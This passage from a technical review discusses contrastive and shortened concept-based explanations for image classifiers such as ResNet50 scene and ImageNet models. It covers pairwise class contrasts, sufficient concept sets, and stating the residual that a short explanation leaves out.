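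These measurements don't show that broader names help readers, and the decision-set experiments in the previous section give some reason to doubt it.

### Explaining one scene against one rival

An explanation of why a classifier chose one label over a particular alternative can be shorter than a full explanation of that label. In an example from *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), "spout" may be enough to explain why a classifier chose "teapot" over "vase", although it doesn't fully explain what makes something a teapot.

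With the subtraction suggested earlier, the same can happen for "bedroom" and "hotel room". These weights are invented:

| | Bed | Pillow | Desk | Suitcase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | +4 | +1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Hotel room | +4 | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2.5 |

The bed and the pillow cancel out, leaving only the desk and the suitcase. If a photograph has neither, the preference for "bedroom" comes from their absence or from the constants.

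Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply this idea to discovered concepts in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. At the network's last layer, a concept's contribution to the choice of class a over class b is

u × v · (w_a − w_b)

where u is the strength of the concept in the image, v is its vector, and w_a and w_b are the class vectors. For beagles against English foxhounds, much of the evidence for "beagle" also supported "foxhound" and partly cancelled out. One concept from the beagle list even favoured the foxhound. An ordinary explanation of "beagle" would have presented it as evidence for a beagle.

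The researchers tested 202 pairs of classes by removing the two highest-ranked concepts from the network's features. This shifted the gap between the two class scores further in the expected direction than removing two random concepts did. The concepts only approximate the features, so the researchers advise caution about the exact size of the contributions. They always used ten concepts per class and did no tests on people, so the experiments don't establish how short a contrast can be or whether it helps people.

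*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) also contrasts any two classes, but its main numerical test covers explanations of a single class. For each ImageNet class, Herdt and Otero Baguer used the explanation to select six pieces of photographs that a ResNet50 had assigned to other classes, then combined the pieces into one image. The network predicted the intended class for 710 of the 1,000 classes. Six pieces can therefore be enough for a prediction, at least in a collage that looks nothing like an ordinary photograph.

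A contrast isn't always shorter than the explanations it replaces. If the bedroom formula has five concepts and the office formula has five different ones, their difference has ten. Visser and colleagues likewise found that more concepts separated beagles from Rhodesian ridgebacks than from foxhounds, and the network seldom confuses beagles with ridgebacks. A researcher who wants a short contrast should fit the difference directly and penalise its length.

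There are also many possible contrasts, since 365 scene types form 66,430 pairs. For one photograph, it is sensible to contrast the network's label with the scene type that has the second-highest class score, because that is the label the network came closest to choosing instead. But a developer who wants an overview of the whole classifier would have more to read than before.

Canizales and colleagues look for another kind of short explanation, a set of concepts that is just sufficient to preserve a prediction. A photograph can have several such sets of different lengths. For example, "bed" alone might preserve the prediction "bedroom", and so might "wardrobe, lamp and curtain". Both explanations would be correct, though they share no concepts. Finding the shortest set can be slow, since 32 concepts have more than four billion possible subsets.

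### Stating what is left out

Every shortened explanation has a remainder, and leaving it unstated can mislead the reader about the score. In the earlier bedroom photograph, the two largest positive contributions are bed +4.2 and windowpane +0.8, which add up to 5.0. The surrogate's score is only 3.8, leaving out the intercept. A more honest short version would be:

bed +4.2, windowpane +0.8, four other visible concepts −1.2

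The remainder needs a sign because here it counts against the prediction. The explanation may also need to give the sum of the four hidden contributions' absolute values, since contributions of +3 and −3 cancel to zero but are not negligible. Here that sum is 1.6.

This line explains the surrogate's score, but the surrogate may not match the network. A short explanation should therefore also give the surrogate's match for the predicted scene group. For example, ELUDE's overall match for the 16 groups is 46.2%, but its match is much higher for "home or hotel" and much lower for "workplace".

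Methods that divide the network's own score can give the size of the residual, as Interpretable Basis Decomposition does. The tissue-image method in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* also adds a residual to its concept contributions, so that together they account for the predicted class's log-odds.

It is unclear how readers would use such a figure. Someone might take "40% unexplained" as a reason to distrust the classifier, although it measures what the explanation leaves out. A study could show two groups the same short list of concepts, tell only one group the unexplained percentage, and ask both to predict what the classifier would do if the bed were painted out of the image.
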